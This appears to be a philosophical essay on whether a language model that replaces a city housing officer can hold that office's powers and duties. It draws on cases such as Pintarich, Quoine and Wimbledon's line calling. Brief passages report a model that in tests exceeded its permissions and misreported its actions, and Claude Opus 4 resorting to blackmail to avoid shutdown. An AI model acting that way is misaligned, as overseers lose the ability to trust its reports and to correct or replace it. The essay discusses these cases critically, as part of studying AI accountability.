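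The tribe met and decided that the book the cats typed would govern them. The example shows that whoever *writes* a law needn't intend anything, but leaves open whether the people who *adopt* it must. If the cats produce a second volume, it binds nobody until the tribe adopts it too, unless the tribe has already resolved to obey whatever the cats type next. The tribe intends to adopt a particular text in the first case and a general rule in the second, but the cats have no authority over the tribe in either case.

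The same question arises about a real ordinance from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023, the councillor Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and received a complete draft within seconds. He revealed where the draft had come from only after the council had passed it. He said the proposal wouldn't have reached a vote if he had revealed this earlier. Rabanos and Spaić call this joint authorship by Rosário and the model. In their view, Rosário had the type and causal intentions, but nobody had the token intention because ChatGPT chose the words.

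This overlooks the councillors' vote to make the text before them law, which involved as much of a token intention as most legislation does. Legislators often pass bills that officials or lobbyists drafted, and nobody thinks the drafters enacted them. Rosário's colleagues may have been mistaken about who wrote the draft, but not about which text they were adopting. ChatGPT's role was like that of a model that drafts letters for a housing officer to sign, since its text changed nobody's rights until the council acted.

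Rabanos and Spaić's argument is stronger on interpretation. A court that wanted to know why the drafter had preferred one word to another would find no answer, though it could still ask what the councillors had understood the chosen word to mean. Porto Alegre is therefore a case in which people adopted the text. Their most speculative scenario, in which a system produces laws with no prompt and no vote, would be a better test. Whether those laws bound anyone would depend on whether people had accepted a rule that gave the system's output that force.

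### A tax letter that nobody meant

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 821,000 Australian dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, discussed payment with both men and then typed some details into a template, which generated a letter. He did not read the letter before it went out. It said the office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, including interest, by the end of January 2015. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later decided he still had to pay most of the interest.

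In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), both sides accepted that if the letter was already a decision to waive the interest, the office couldn't decide again. Two of the three judges held that it wasn't. They thought a decision generally requires a conclusion that someone has reached through a mental process, and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, and they agreed that its natural meaning was that the payment would clear the whole debt. But Celantano had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest. He hadn't known the sentence about interest would be in the letter, and he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair to Pintarich, but they expected such mix-ups to be rare.

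Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it was enough that an authorised officer, doing his ordinary job, had sent something that anybody would take for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, he couldn't have disowned it afterwards. A court's order is still an order even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. A tax demand from a dog catcher would be different, because he has no authority over tax. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to treat the letter's payment arrangement as a decision while disregarding what it conveyed about the interest. He warned that a concept of decision tied to human mental processes was quickly becoming outdated.

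The majority therefore looked for something in an official's mind behind each decision. Kerr required only that an authorized officer meant to send a letter, and thought its effect depended on the rules and on how people would understand it.

The majority's test raises a problem for the assumption that a housing officer can grant a claim without opening the file. An officer who approves a pile of unread claims has at least concluded that the applicants should have rooms, so her grants might be valid. But she would fail the trial judge's version of the test, which also required deliberation, assessment or analysis. A letter that a model wrote and sent overnight would fail both versions, and would have no effect unless some other rule gave it one.

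Australia has many such rules, and *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a count of 29 provisions that explicitly allow computers to make decisions on officials' behalf. A visa that a program grants under such a provision permits its holder to enter the country. If creating an institutional fact required a mental process, no parliament could dispense with it in this way. *Pintarich* is better read as an account of what Australian law requires when no statute says otherwise, and the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. Huggins thinks the High Court missed an opportunity to reconsider the matter when it refused to hear a further appeal.

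### Trades that nobody chose

Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was an offer he had accepted by paying. The court refused to let him raise this for the first time on appeal. He might have done better with this argument, because contract law already covers machines that act without human supervision.

In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market almost without orders. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold the cryptocurrency Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the usual price, without any person choosing the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the contracts were not binding because of a unilateral mistake, meaning roughly that the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 knew it. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency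 case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges rejected this argument and held Quoine liable.

Since the trades were between programs, the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. It chose that of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen. According to the law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, it did so because an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer set it to do. *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, by the law firm WongPartnership, describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The court considered what he knew at any time from writing the program until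 the contracts were made. The defence failed on the facts. According to Asia Law Network, the court thought the buyers' mistake was about how the platform operated, which wasn't the kind of mistake the defence required.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong. The reasonable trader is hypothetical, so this test does not depend on anyone's actual state of mind.

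Under *Quoine*, people must intend the trading arrangement but need not intend each trade. Setting up the programs and agreeing to trade on the exchange's terms was enough to form contracts. The programmer's knowledge was relevant to whether those contracts could be undone.

It is less clear how the programmer test would work for a language model. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* distinguishes deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input, from non-deterministic ones. Language models usually fall into the second group, because the software picks each word partly at random. The main difficulty, however, is that a developer can turn this randomness off and still not know what the model will write to a particular applicant. Boonen chose the price at which his program sold, but the officer who writes the housing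 model's instructions doesn't choose its sentences. A court could ask what sort of letters she expected, but it would rarely find that she had anything in mind about the disputed letter.

### Line calls at Wimbledon

Tennis has gone further than tax offices in letting a machine's output stand as a ruling, without needing a language model. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system. According to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point*, about 12 cameras track the ball at 340 frames a second, and software works out where it bounced. If it landed out, the system calls it out and the point is over. Players could challenge a line judge's call, but they can't challenge the system's, according to the BBC's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy*. The system's output is therefore the ruling itself rather than evidence for an umpire to weigh.

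Searle classed an umpire's call as both an assertion and a declaration. The umpire can be wrong about where the ball landed and still settle the point. An electronic line call also stands even if it is wrong by a few millimetres. Here too the intention concerns the general rule, because the organisers intended the system's calls to count but nobody intends a particular ball to be out.

The Associated Press' *Wimbledon call is wrong because the electronic system wasn't on* (2025) describes a July 2025 incident that shows the limits of that rule. On Centre Court, a shot landed clearly long, but the system was off and made no call. The umpire ordered the players to replay the point. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who would have won the game on a correct call, went on to lose it. According to theScore, the All England Club blamed an operator's error and said that the umpire had followed the established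 process. The absence of a call means "in" only while the system is working, so when it is off, the umpire has to use the authority he never lost. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon why electronic line calling is causing controversy* reports that Wimbledon keeps about 80 match assistants on hand in case the technology fails.

The line-calling system resembles the ticket machine more than the housing officer, and few people would say it has authority over the players. Still, a city could follow Wimbledon's example and decide that its model's letters count as grants, even if nobody intends each one. But some rules require a state of mind because the city wrote them that way. If a room depends on an officer being satisfied that the applicant has nowhere to sleep, the city would have to change that rule before the model's letters could replace the officer.

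## Who owes the obligations of the role

Suppose the city does change its rules, so that the model's letters count as grants and refusals regardless of what anyone intends. The officer's power came with duties, and the new rules don't settle what happens to them. One night the husband of the woman who fled writes to the housing office, says he is worried about her and asks where she is staying. The model replies with the name of the hotel. Somebody owed her confidentiality and failed her. It matters to her who that was, because she has to move tonight and will want an explanation in the morning.

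### Hardimon on role obligations

Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) defines a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the obligation demands, and the role also gives the obligation its force. For example, a bus driver has to stop for people waiting at a bus stop because picking them up is part of a bus driver's function, even though he has promised them nothing. Hardimon applies the idea to citizens and sisters as well as to people with jobs.

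Hardimon argues against what he calls the standard view, on which people acquire the obligations of a role by signing on for it. On that view, it is doubtful whether roles that nobody signs on for, such as being a sister, carry any obligations. Hardimon thinks this distorts morality. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, replies that the standard view, properly stated, is standard because it is true.

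The dispute bears on the model because the model never agreed to anything. The officer applied for her job and accepted it, so a defender of the standard view can say that this one undertaking covers duties she hadn't yet heard of, including her predecessor's unfinished cases. Nobody asked the model, and if someone did and it answered "I accept", we would have to ask whether it can undertake anything. On the simplest version of the standard view, then, the model has no role obligations. Hardimon's account leaves more room for them, since a sister has obligations without having agreed to them. But he still takes a role obligation to be a moral requirement, so the role's occupant must be able to have moral requirements. He explains where an occupant's obligations come from but leaves open who or what can occupy a role.

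Another approach starts from what the role means to its occupant. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* argues that someone who identifies with her role has a weighty reason to do its duties, because she achieves meaning and self-determination by doing them. It is hard to see how this would apply to a language model. It also doesn't seem to explain what the office owes an applicant, who has just as strong a claim to a decision from an officer who does the job only for the money.

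The officer owes the duties of the role to particular people. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, observes that moral theory usually starts from what people owe one another regardless of their relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts these general duties with obligations we owe only to some people, such as friends, colleagues and people we have made promises to. The officer has to hear this applicant because she has made a claim, and whoever takes over the duty has to owe it to her.

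### The office, the predecessor and the principal

The officer inherits obligations from three sources, and the model fits each of them differently.

The officer's post requires her to hear both sides. Suppose the woman's landlord emails to say that she still has a key and could go home. Before refusing the claim on that ground, the officer has to tell the woman what he wrote and let her answer. Anyone who held the post would have this duty, whoever appointed them and whatever they had promised. A city could build the same step into its software, so that no refusal goes out until the applicant has had a chance to respond to the evidence against her. The model might even do this better than a tired officer on a night shift.

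A new officer inherits her predecessor's open cases and promises. If he told an applicant with a bad knee on Friday that she would have a ground-floor room, the new officer has to honour that on Monday. With a model, it is less obvious what counts as a change of occupant. The supplier may replace one version with another overnight while the post, the letterhead and the case files stay the same. If the obligation belongs to the post, the new version takes it over just as a new officer would. In practice, though, the promise may exist only in a chat that the new version cannot see. Promises can also get lost when one human officer replaces another, but the new officer can telephone her predecessor to ask about them.

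The duty of confidentiality comes from the principal. The city has promised applicants that it will keep their whereabouts private, and a city officer has to keep this promise although she didn't make it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss a similar case, in which the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Students, journalists and collaborators write to her and expect different things to stay private. A human assistant would learn these expectations through training and conversation, and she could ask him whether he saw why they mattered. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent. They want the principal to set down rules, values and conditions for referring a matter to her before the agent starts work, then to inspect what it did and revise these instructions. A human assistant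 would take on a duty of confidentiality himself, but on their account the head of the group discharges a duty of her own by writing and revising the agent's instructions.

These obligations can conflict. A manager who is short of money might tell the officer to refuse everyone without documents, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency housing office. Collins argues in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that an organisation's purposes ground its members' role obligations, and she distinguishes the fundamental demands of a role from those that the organisation imposes. When an imposed demand conflicts with morality, she thinks the role itself often obliges its occupant to try to change that demand. The officer's principal can therefore be both the source of her duties and the one telling her to neglect them, which makes it harder to hold that the principal alone owes all the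 obligations of the role.

### Performing a duty, answering for it and putting things right

If a tenant's brother pays her rent, he has done what her duty required, but the landlord couldn't have sued him for the money. Performing a duty is therefore different from owing it, and both are different from answering for a breach or remedying it. The table covers the housing office's main powers, assuming the city has replaced the officer with a model and kept some people in charge of it.

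| Power | Paired duty, and its source | Who could perform it | Who could answer for a breach | Who could remedy a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grant a room | keep to the city's rules and budget (principal) | the model, where the rules are clear | the supervising officer and the city | the city, by paying the hotel and tightening the model's limits |
| refuse a claim | hear both sides and give reasons (office) | the model, unless the rules call for an official's own judgement | the supervising officer and the city | an officer or appeal body, by reopening the claim |
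| cancel a grant | honour earlier grants and promises unless there is a lawful ground not to (predecessor) | the model, if the files record them | the city | the city, by restoring the room or paying for another |
| demand personal details | keep them confidential (principal) | the model, together with whoever controls its access to the files | whoever gave it that access, and the city | the city, by moving the applicant, though nobody can make her husband forget the address |
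| name a temporary officer | choose someone suitable and supervise them (office) | an officer, with the model perhaps checking references | the city | an officer who can end the appointment and review the grants made under it |

The model appears often in the column on performance and never in the last two, partly because in my example a city is responsible for the software. The city could let the model reopen a refusal when an applicant complains, which would be a remedy of sorts, and could have it write an explanation. But an explanation written afterward may not describe what produced the refusal, and someone who answers for a decision is also expected to bear some of the consequences if the explanation is poor.

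Performing the role well depends on the model keeping within its limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September 2026, describes how OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model that, in tests, sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission and misreported what it had done. This is a good reason not to put such a model in charge of the northern district. But it doesn't show whether the model had a *duty* to stay within its authorised scope, since an officer can have that duty and keep breaking it, and a lock can be perfectly reliable without having any duties.

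### Moral agents and things that can be sanctioned

Miller thinks only a moral agent can owe a duty, which would explain why the model is missing from the last two columns. His view fits Hardimon's definition well. It is harder to apply to the city, which owes the applicant a room although it is not a person, unless the city's duties are really duties of the people who run it.

Being a moral agent also doesn't mean taking the blame for everything one does at work. Schmitz and Bryson describe a "public service bargain", an idea they take from Hood and Lodge, in which officials accept limits on their discretion in return for little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. If the officer refuses the woman under a bad rule, responsibility passes to whoever made the rule, and eventually to elected politicians. A model with wide discretion would upset the bargain, because it would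 be free of blame without having given up any discretion.

A less demanding view is that anything open to sanction can owe a duty. The best-developed version concerns assertion, which Butlin and Viebahn restrict in *AI assertion* to speakers that others can sanction. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out their three conditions on being open to sanction:

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
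2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the first condition, and that some may meet the second because developers use human ratings to train them. To show why the third is needed, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say its users had sanctioned it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. They suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

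It is not obvious whether this extends to declarations. A liar loses credibility when people stop believing her. But as long as the officer holds her post, the hotel has to let the applicant in, even if it doesn't believe her letter and her record is terrible. So for declarations we would have to replace credibility with something like standing. Others would keep track of how the officer used her power, she would be sensitive to this, and losing the post would be bad for her.

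An officer in her last week before retirement, whose pension is safe and who doesn't care what her colleagues think, would lose almost nothing if she were removed from her post. Yet her grants are valid and she still owes applicants a hearing. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that their conditions concern what sort of thing can take part in a practice, and that she is still the sort of being whose life can go better or worse. I think that reply works, but it makes the conditions more plausible for the duties that come with declaring than for declaring itself. Wimbledon gives effect to the calls of a system that nobody can sanction, and a city could do the same with letters a system issues.

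Williams and Bayne think a chatbot that fails the third condition can still make proto-assertions, which are a step on the way to assertions. They compare it to a toddler who says "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. Perhaps a model could similarly have partial duties. Offices already expect less of trainees. But an applicant whose case goes to a trainee still has a right to a full hearing, so a senior officer has to take on whatever duties the trainee doesn't have. Likewise, if a model had only partial duties, someone else would have to owe the rest.

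### Ships, rivers and bundles of obligations

The question of what models are like may be a distraction. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community confers on something to solve a practical problem. The bundle includes what the entity owes others (its responsibilities) and what others owe it (its rights). A community can confer only part of the bundle, so a system might be liable to sanctions without having a vote. But the entity has to be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences.

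Their two main examples are ships and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. In maritime law, someone with a claim can sue the ship itself. Even if the owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship in port and sell it if nobody pays. The Whanganui became a legal person in 2017, after more than a hundred years of struggle. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor and have a duty to look after it. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious, and the law on the river doesn't describe it as conscious either. The ship's bundle consists mostly of liabilities, while the river's consists mostly of what people owe to it.

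Leibo and colleagues are especially concerned with AI systems that nobody owns. A system might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner's death. If it harmed someone, the victim would have nobody to sue. If the law treated the system as a person, the authorities could seize its money and "arrest" its software.

The examples show that a community can attach liabilities and rights to things without minds. But the ship and the river aren't much like a housing officer. When a court sells a ship, the claimant gets the proceeds and the owner bears the loss, so suing the ship is largely a way of reaching the owner's property. Nobody expects a ship to hear both sides or keep information confidential. The river makes no decisions about anyone, and people have to speak for it.

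Another example from Leibo and colleagues is an AI executor trained on a dead person's own data. It is more like an officer than a ship or a river is, because it settles disputes between the heirs. They argue that it needs to be faithful to the dead person's values, consistent, competent with money and hard to manipulate, but need not be conscious. This is persuasive about who could do the job well. But they also accept that there is a case for involving a human, if only to sign off the result and take responsibility for its fairness. They hold that a distinction is worth drawing if it makes a practical difference, and the distinction between doing the job and answering for it seems to make one.

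A community can also confer a duty in name only. The council could resolve, with everybody's acceptance, that the model owes every applicant a hearing. If nothing happened when the model refused people unheard, the resolution would have given them very little. Leibo and colleagues would presumably agree, since they spend much of their paper on how to make sanctions effective. One of their suggestions comes from Roman law, under which an owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable only up to its value. A city could likewise deposit 100,000 euros to cover its model's mistakes. Applicants would then know where to claim, but the money would still have come from the city, and the cap would leave them worse off if the damage exceeded it.

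### The organisation and the people in it

In the housing office, the city is the obvious candidate. Leibo and colleagues consider requiring a responsible owner or guardian for every AI system but think it wouldn't be enough, because owners die or disappear, and those who can be found may argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. A city is unlikely to disappear. On foresight, Baum and colleagues argue that a principal is answerable for what her agent does regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, which they call strict moral answerability, the city owes the woman an account of how her husband got the address even if its instructions were sensible and nobody could have predicted the model's reply.

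They also distinguish failures at four stages, which would make the account more useful to her than a bare admission that the city did it. Perhaps the office never told the model to keep addresses secret, or perhaps it did, but whoever configured the software wrote a rule covering only telephone numbers. The model may have had the right rule and not followed it. Or it may have made the same mistake last month, and nobody read the logs.

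Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility gets lost between an AI system and a bureaucracy. They blame these on decisions about the design of the technology and the institution, and deny that using AI makes them inevitable. They want clear lines of accountability through human beings. The tribunal in *Moffatt* similarly refused to let an airline shift responsibility to its chatbot.

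Assigning every obligation to the organisation may still leave something out. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people take on in speaking are directed at particular parties, so the responsibility gap a chatbot creates is interpersonal. The applicant with the bad knee spent half an hour explaining it to the model, and the model told her she could have the ground floor. If she later feels let down, a cheque from the city's legal department doesn't quite address that. I doubt this matters much for a formal letter on the city's paper, which she would take to come from the city anyway, but it matters more for a long conversation at night.

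A city also can't explain or apologise except through somebody. Brown's work on mixed groups of humans and AI systems takes this up. He defends what he calls Group Moral Property Individualism, the view that a group's moral properties, such as its obligations and its blameworthiness, depend on those of its members. If no member has any moral properties, the group can't have any either. For mixed groups, he adds that a group can have a moral property only if two conditions hold:

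1. Morally capable members are suitably distributed across the relevant roles.
2. These members remain causally and normatively connected to what the group does.

A housing office whose only remaining employee is the caretaker would fail the test, because nothing he does affects the claims. A supervisor who reads the complaints but has no control over the model would have no causal connection to its letters. An engineer who can change the model's settings but is not entitled to decide housing policy would have a causal connection but not a normative one, or at least not the right one. An officer who sets the model's limits, checks a sample of its letters and can overturn them seems to have both connections.

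Brown's opponents think that moral properties can emerge at the level of the group, much as List thinks that a company can respond to moral reasons as a whole. A wall can be strong enough to hold up a roof although no brick in it is, so a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Brown needs a reason to think that obligations are different. One possible reason is that when a group has an obligation, someone has to be able to recognise it and act on it for the group, whereas a wall can hold up a roof without anyone acting for it.

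The thesis fits his claim that an AI system can hold an agential role. The model can be a member of the housing office and have the power to change people's positions, while the office's moral obligations depend on its human members. But this seems to imply, uncomfortably, that an organisation could rid itself of its moral obligations by removing the last person from a relevant position. It would still have its legal obligations, because a city remains liable even when it has no staff. Baum and colleagues' point about precautions also applies to the people who removed that last person. They could have kept someone in the post, so they have to answer for what happened without one.

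### Whether retraining and deletion are sanctions

After the husband's email, the city might have its supplier retrain or delete the model. People sometimes call this holding the model accountable. One way to tell a sanction from a repair is to ask whether it would still work if the recipient didn't mind. A fine wouldn't work on an officer who didn't care about money. Retraining is a repair by this test, like replacing a car's brake pads, because it changes what the model does whether or not the model minds.

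By this test, much of what managers do to people is also repair. An officer who forgets to hear both sides may have to take a course meant to improve her, not to hurt her. So the fact that engineers retrain a model doesn't show that it has no duties. But the city could also discipline the officer, and it is unclear whether it could discipline the model in any comparable way.

Leibo and colleagues list four functions of sanctions: deterring others, satisfying people's need for justice, taking a faulty system out of operation and reforming the offender. Deleting a model serves the third function and retraining it serves the fourth, but scrapping or repairing a boiler serves them too. If the applicant feels better once the city has deleted the model, the deletion may also satisfy her need for justice, though that depends more on her state of mind than on the model's.

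Deterrence is the most interesting case because some models act differently when they face being shut down. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail to prevent it. That makes the model less like the thermometer, and it might seem able to meet Schmitz and Bryson's requirement that officials respond to penalties. But Butlin and Viebahn's third condition requires that the penalty be bad for the model, and acting to avoid a penalty doesn't establish that. The experiment also gives us reason to be wary of threatening models with deletion, since a model can avoid deletion by hiding its mistakes instead of making fewer.

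Leibo and colleagues cite a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems property rights, so that they would have something else to lose. But a sanctioned AI agent might escape by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. A person can't so easily leave behind her name, her face and everyone who knows her. Leibo and colleagues suggest registering agents and blocking the transfer of their identities, or letting new agents inherit the bad reputation of those that created them. These measures might make a sanction harder to evade, but they wouldn't make it fall on the model rather than its owner. If a court suspended the housing model's registration, the city would have to bring back staff and pay them overtime. That could be an excellent way to make the city more careful, but the duty would then be the city's.

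### Power without duty

Hohfeld's scheme allows one party to have a power and another to have the duties connected with its use. In tennis, for example, the line-calling system settles the point but has no duties to the players. The club has the duty to keep the system switched on, so Pavlyuchenkova could complain to the club when it was off.

For an applicant to be in a similar position, she has to know who owes her the duty, and that party has to be able to tell her why the decision went against her. She can see who owes the duty from the city's name on the letter, but explaining the decision is harder if the supervising officer has only the letter. Timing also matters, because if she is refused at eleven at night and an officer reverses the refusal at nine the next morning, she has already spent the night without what she applied for.

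Separating who owes a duty from who can carry it out can also change the duty itself. Suppose the city owes the woman a fair hearing, but nobody there can affect how the model treats her claim. The city can do little to make the hearing fair, but it can pay her if the hearing is unfair, so its duty to hear her becomes, in practice, a duty to compensate her. Compensation would be enough for a lost parcel, but this woman needs the hearing itself because her husband knows where she is sleeping.

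The problem is worst under the bolder council's resolution, which makes the model alone the officer for the northern district. If the resolution gave the model the exclusive power to grant rooms and left every duty with the city, an applicant whom the model wrongly refused could complain to the city, receive an apology and perhaps win damages, but nobody at the city could give her a room. To avoid this, the council would have to keep a power to overrule the model and give that power to someone who is available to use it.

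## Why a role can ask for more than its assigned functions

Suppose the council keeps the power to overrule the model and assigns that power to an officer who is on duty all night. The model does the rest of the work, following a specification that lists its tasks: read the claim, check it against the city's rules, ask for missing documents, decide, write the letter and book the room. After a year, it does each of these as well as the human officers did. But a role can require more than its assigned tasks, so the model may still not be doing the officer's whole job, and calling it the occupant of the role may add more than a title.

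Someone who disagrees might be making either of two claims, which need different arguments. The first is that the list leaves out something the role requires, in which case a longer list might help. The second is that no list of tasks could amount to a role.

### Functions and roles in Basic Formal Ontology

Designers of scientific databases have had to define "function" and "role" carefully, because biologists often use the words interchangeably. Many of these designers use Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a small set of very general categories for describing data consistently. In *Function, role and disposition in Basic Formal Ontology*, Arp and Smith (2011) explain how BFO distinguishes functions from roles.

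In BFO, a thing has a function because of its physical make-up, and it has that make-up because it evolved or was designed to do something. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a hammer's is to drive in nails. *Capabilities*, by Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, describes a function more simply as the rationale for a thing's existence. A ladle that never leaves the stockroom still has the function of holding liquids.

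A role depends on circumstances that its bearer doesn't have to be in. A heart can be a lion's dinner or a museum exhibit, though it didn't evolve to be either. A bearer can also lose a role without changing physically. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) gives the example of a student who stops being a student at graduation but has the same body as the day before.

By this standard, allocating rooms isn't a function of the language model, which its developers built to handle almost any kind of text. It may be a function of the system that the city's contractors built around the model. But being the emergency accommodation officer would be a role, because the system could lose that position without anyone changing its code.

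Arp and Smith also distinguish having a role from playing it. A passenger who lands an airliner in an emergency plays the role of pilot but doesn't have it, even if she performs all of a pilot's tasks superbly.

BFO's contrast gives a reason to think that a role differs from a function, but not that a role requires more. BFO counts a stone that marks a boundary as having a role, even though the stone has no obligations. *Structured Descriptions of Roles, Activities, and Procedures in the Roman Constitution* (2015), which applies the idea to public offices, adds that social roles imply privileges and obligations, depending on how someone specifies the role.

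The contrast between roles and functions is also disputed. *Why functions are not special dispositions* argues that functions are externally grounded too, in which case roles would differ from them mainly in being optional. Toyoshima (2019), in *Roles and Their Siblings in Basic Formal Ontology*, finds that people use the word "role" for things in five BFO categories, including function.

A further problem is that software can have neither functions nor roles under the 2020 version of BFO, as Neuhaus (2025) points out in *Dispositions and Roles of Generically Dependent Entities*. Only things such as people, machines and places can have them, whereas a program, like a novel, exists through its copies. Neuhaus finds no good reason for this restriction and wants to remove it.

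Barry Smith suggested to Neuhaus that claims about a program's role are really about the things that carry copies of it. As Neuhaus reconstructs the idea, a program has a role if and only if everything that carries a copy has that role. Oddly, this means that if a student has the housing office's model on her laptop, the model isn't the housing officer, because her laptop isn't. It seems better to say that only the copy the city has deployed could be the officer. Neuhaus's proposal would allow software to have roles, but it wouldn't show that a city had made any software its housing officer.

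### What a specification leaves out

Suppose the city's scheme has four categories of claimant: people evicted by a landlord, people whose home has burned or flooded, people fleeing violence, and people leaving hospital or prison. A woman has spent six years as a live-in carer for an old man. He died this morning, and his son has already changed the locks. She has lost her home but fits none of the four categories, because she had no landlord, the house is undamaged, nobody has threatened her, and she hasn't been in hospital or prison.

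An officer who opens this claim has to do something about it, because her post exists to help people who have nowhere safe to sleep. She could read "evicted" generously, ask her manager for permission to make an exception, or find the carer a bed at a charity. She may still have to refuse the claim, but she can't close the case just because none of the four boxes fits. A model that has to sort claims into categories and apply the rule for each might find no match and close the case. It would have performed its tasks correctly, but the carer would still have nowhere safe to sleep.

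The model might judge the carer's case very well if someone asked it to, but nobody thought to ask. An officer has a duty to deal with the case whether or not anyone foresaw it. This point is different from Miller's argument that machines can't make discretionary judgements.

An officer also has to interpret what her post is for, and this sometimes means refusing an instruction. Suppose the city wants every claim decided within four hours, and a manager worried about his figures tells staff to record overdue claims as withdrawn. The target is meant to stop people from waiting half the night. An officer who understands this can see that the instruction defeats that purpose, and refusing to falsify the records is part of doing her job properly.

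Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, that subordinates in general must sometimes disobey an unethical order and take responsibility for doing so. They accept that developers can and should build refusals into an AI system. But these limits typically apply only to the people who use the system, not to designers who can change its settings. The housing model might refuse to give one applicant another's address, but start recording late claims as withdrawn as soon as the manager edits its instructions. A supplier could set limits that the city can't change, but the supplier could still change them.

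A manager can get rid of a stubborn officer, but he has to dismiss or move her, and she can tell someone why. If he deletes the sentence in a model's instructions that led it to object, there may be nobody left to report the objection.

The philosopher Max Gab thinks that theorists of institutions say too little about how people relate to their roles. Gab's *Institutions, Roles, and Agency* treats acting in a role as a kind of perspective taking, in which a person internalises and idealises the role. This helps to explain the officer's refusal, since she can compare the manager's instruction with her idea of what a housing officer should be. A model can describe an ideal housing officer, but for the description to serve the same purpose, it would have to affect what the model did when its current instructions conflicted with that ideal.

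The deployer writes the specification, but other people can acquire claims that it doesn't include. Earp and colleagues use the example of a nanny, whose contract is with the parents but whose relationship with the child has its own norms of care and discipline. In the housing office, an officer might ask a hotel's night clerk to hold his last room until midnight while she checks a claim. He agrees and turns away a paying guest. If she then finds the applicant a bed elsewhere, she ought to call him back.

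Her duty to tell the clerk if she no longer needs the room arose from her request and his response. She didn't inherit it, because neither her predecessor nor the city had it before she called. If a model made the same request and releasing unneeded rooms wasn't among its assigned tasks, the clerk would keep the room empty while the model's record showed every task complete. The city may be the one that owes him the call, but the model's task list would still omit that duty.

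Finally, a role can change while its specification stays the same. Earp and colleagues note that patients once expected doctors to decide for them, but that over recent decades many have come to expect a share in the decision. Suppose that housing officers begin sending applicants directions and the name of the night clerk, because people keep getting lost on the way to hotels. After a few years, charities have stopped printing maps, and applicants complain about the one officer who doesn't send them directions. The manual still says only "send the grant letter". A model installed before the change would keep sending only the letter, and would gradually become a poor housing officer.

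This fits BFO's view that a role depends on the bearer's circumstances. But not every habit creates a duty. If all the officers drink tea at ten, nobody is entitled to demand that they do. Giving directions differs in that applicants and charities rely on the directions and object when they don't arrive. Practice can also get worse. If officers gradually started demanding documents that the rules don't require, a model that kept to its original specification would be doing better than they were.

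### Norms for AI systems in social roles

If a list of tasks isn't enough to judge an AI system by, one could use the standards that people apply to anyone in the same position. Earp and colleagues begin with a chatbot that tells a lonely user it can't discuss his personal life. The reply would be reasonable from a mathematics tutor, but alarming from a mental health screener in a wellness app. Whether the same reply is acceptable therefore depends on the chatbot's relationship with the user.

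The relational norms model describes a relationship by how much people expect it to involve each of four kinds of cooperation: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything back. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them, and hierarchy means coordinating when one party has authority over another. In a US sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than how closely the parties were related, how close they felt or how much they depended on each other.

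Under the model, the housing officer and the applicant would presumably have a relationship of hierarchy with some care, and no transaction or mating. That explains why a hotel may ask an applicant's employer to pay for her room, but an officer who asked her for a favour in return for granting her a room would be corrupt, even if the specification of the officer's role did not mention favours.

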